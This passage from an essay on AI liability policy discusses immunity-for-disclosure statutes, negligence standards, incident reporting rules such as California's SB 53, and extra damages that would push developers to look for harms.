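Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that immunity of this kind could freeze safety practices while people still understand little about AI safety. Illinois SB 3444, which offers immunity in return for published safety documents, has this weakness. Haykel's argument for such an exchange is that companies may accept audits and disclose more if they need not fear lawsuits. That would address Ramakrishnan's worry about suppressed evidence. A legislature could also reduce damages for developers that comply, instead of granting them immunity. In the example, the second developer would still choose full testing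 if it expected to pay for more than 30 per cent of the harm.

Safety rules make lawsuits easier to decide if they don't grant developers immunity. Courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and compliance as evidence of care but not a complete defence. They also consider industry standards, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that this already gives voluntary AI standards legal force. A developer that ignored a test its rivals routinely used would have trouble convincing a jury that it had been careful. But if all developers used the same weak test, a jury might accept it as reasonable.

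Audits and incident reports can also supply evidence that victims and insurers could not get themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore welcome California's move from a 2024 bill centred on liability, which the governor vetoed, to the reporting requirements of SB 53. They argue that officials could have required reports of cyberattacks twenty years earlier if they had not expected insurers and other companies to collect the data. But Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators know little more than insurers about which AI safeguards work, so reporting may have to come before detailed rules.

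Liability can encourage developers to look for dangers that no rule yet mentions. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that injures someone should pay extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose such harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for it. After a catastrophe, directors who had hired no such experts could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would be enough, because a developer could still fear that its own records would be used against it in court, and extra damages would not deter one that was already going bankrupt.
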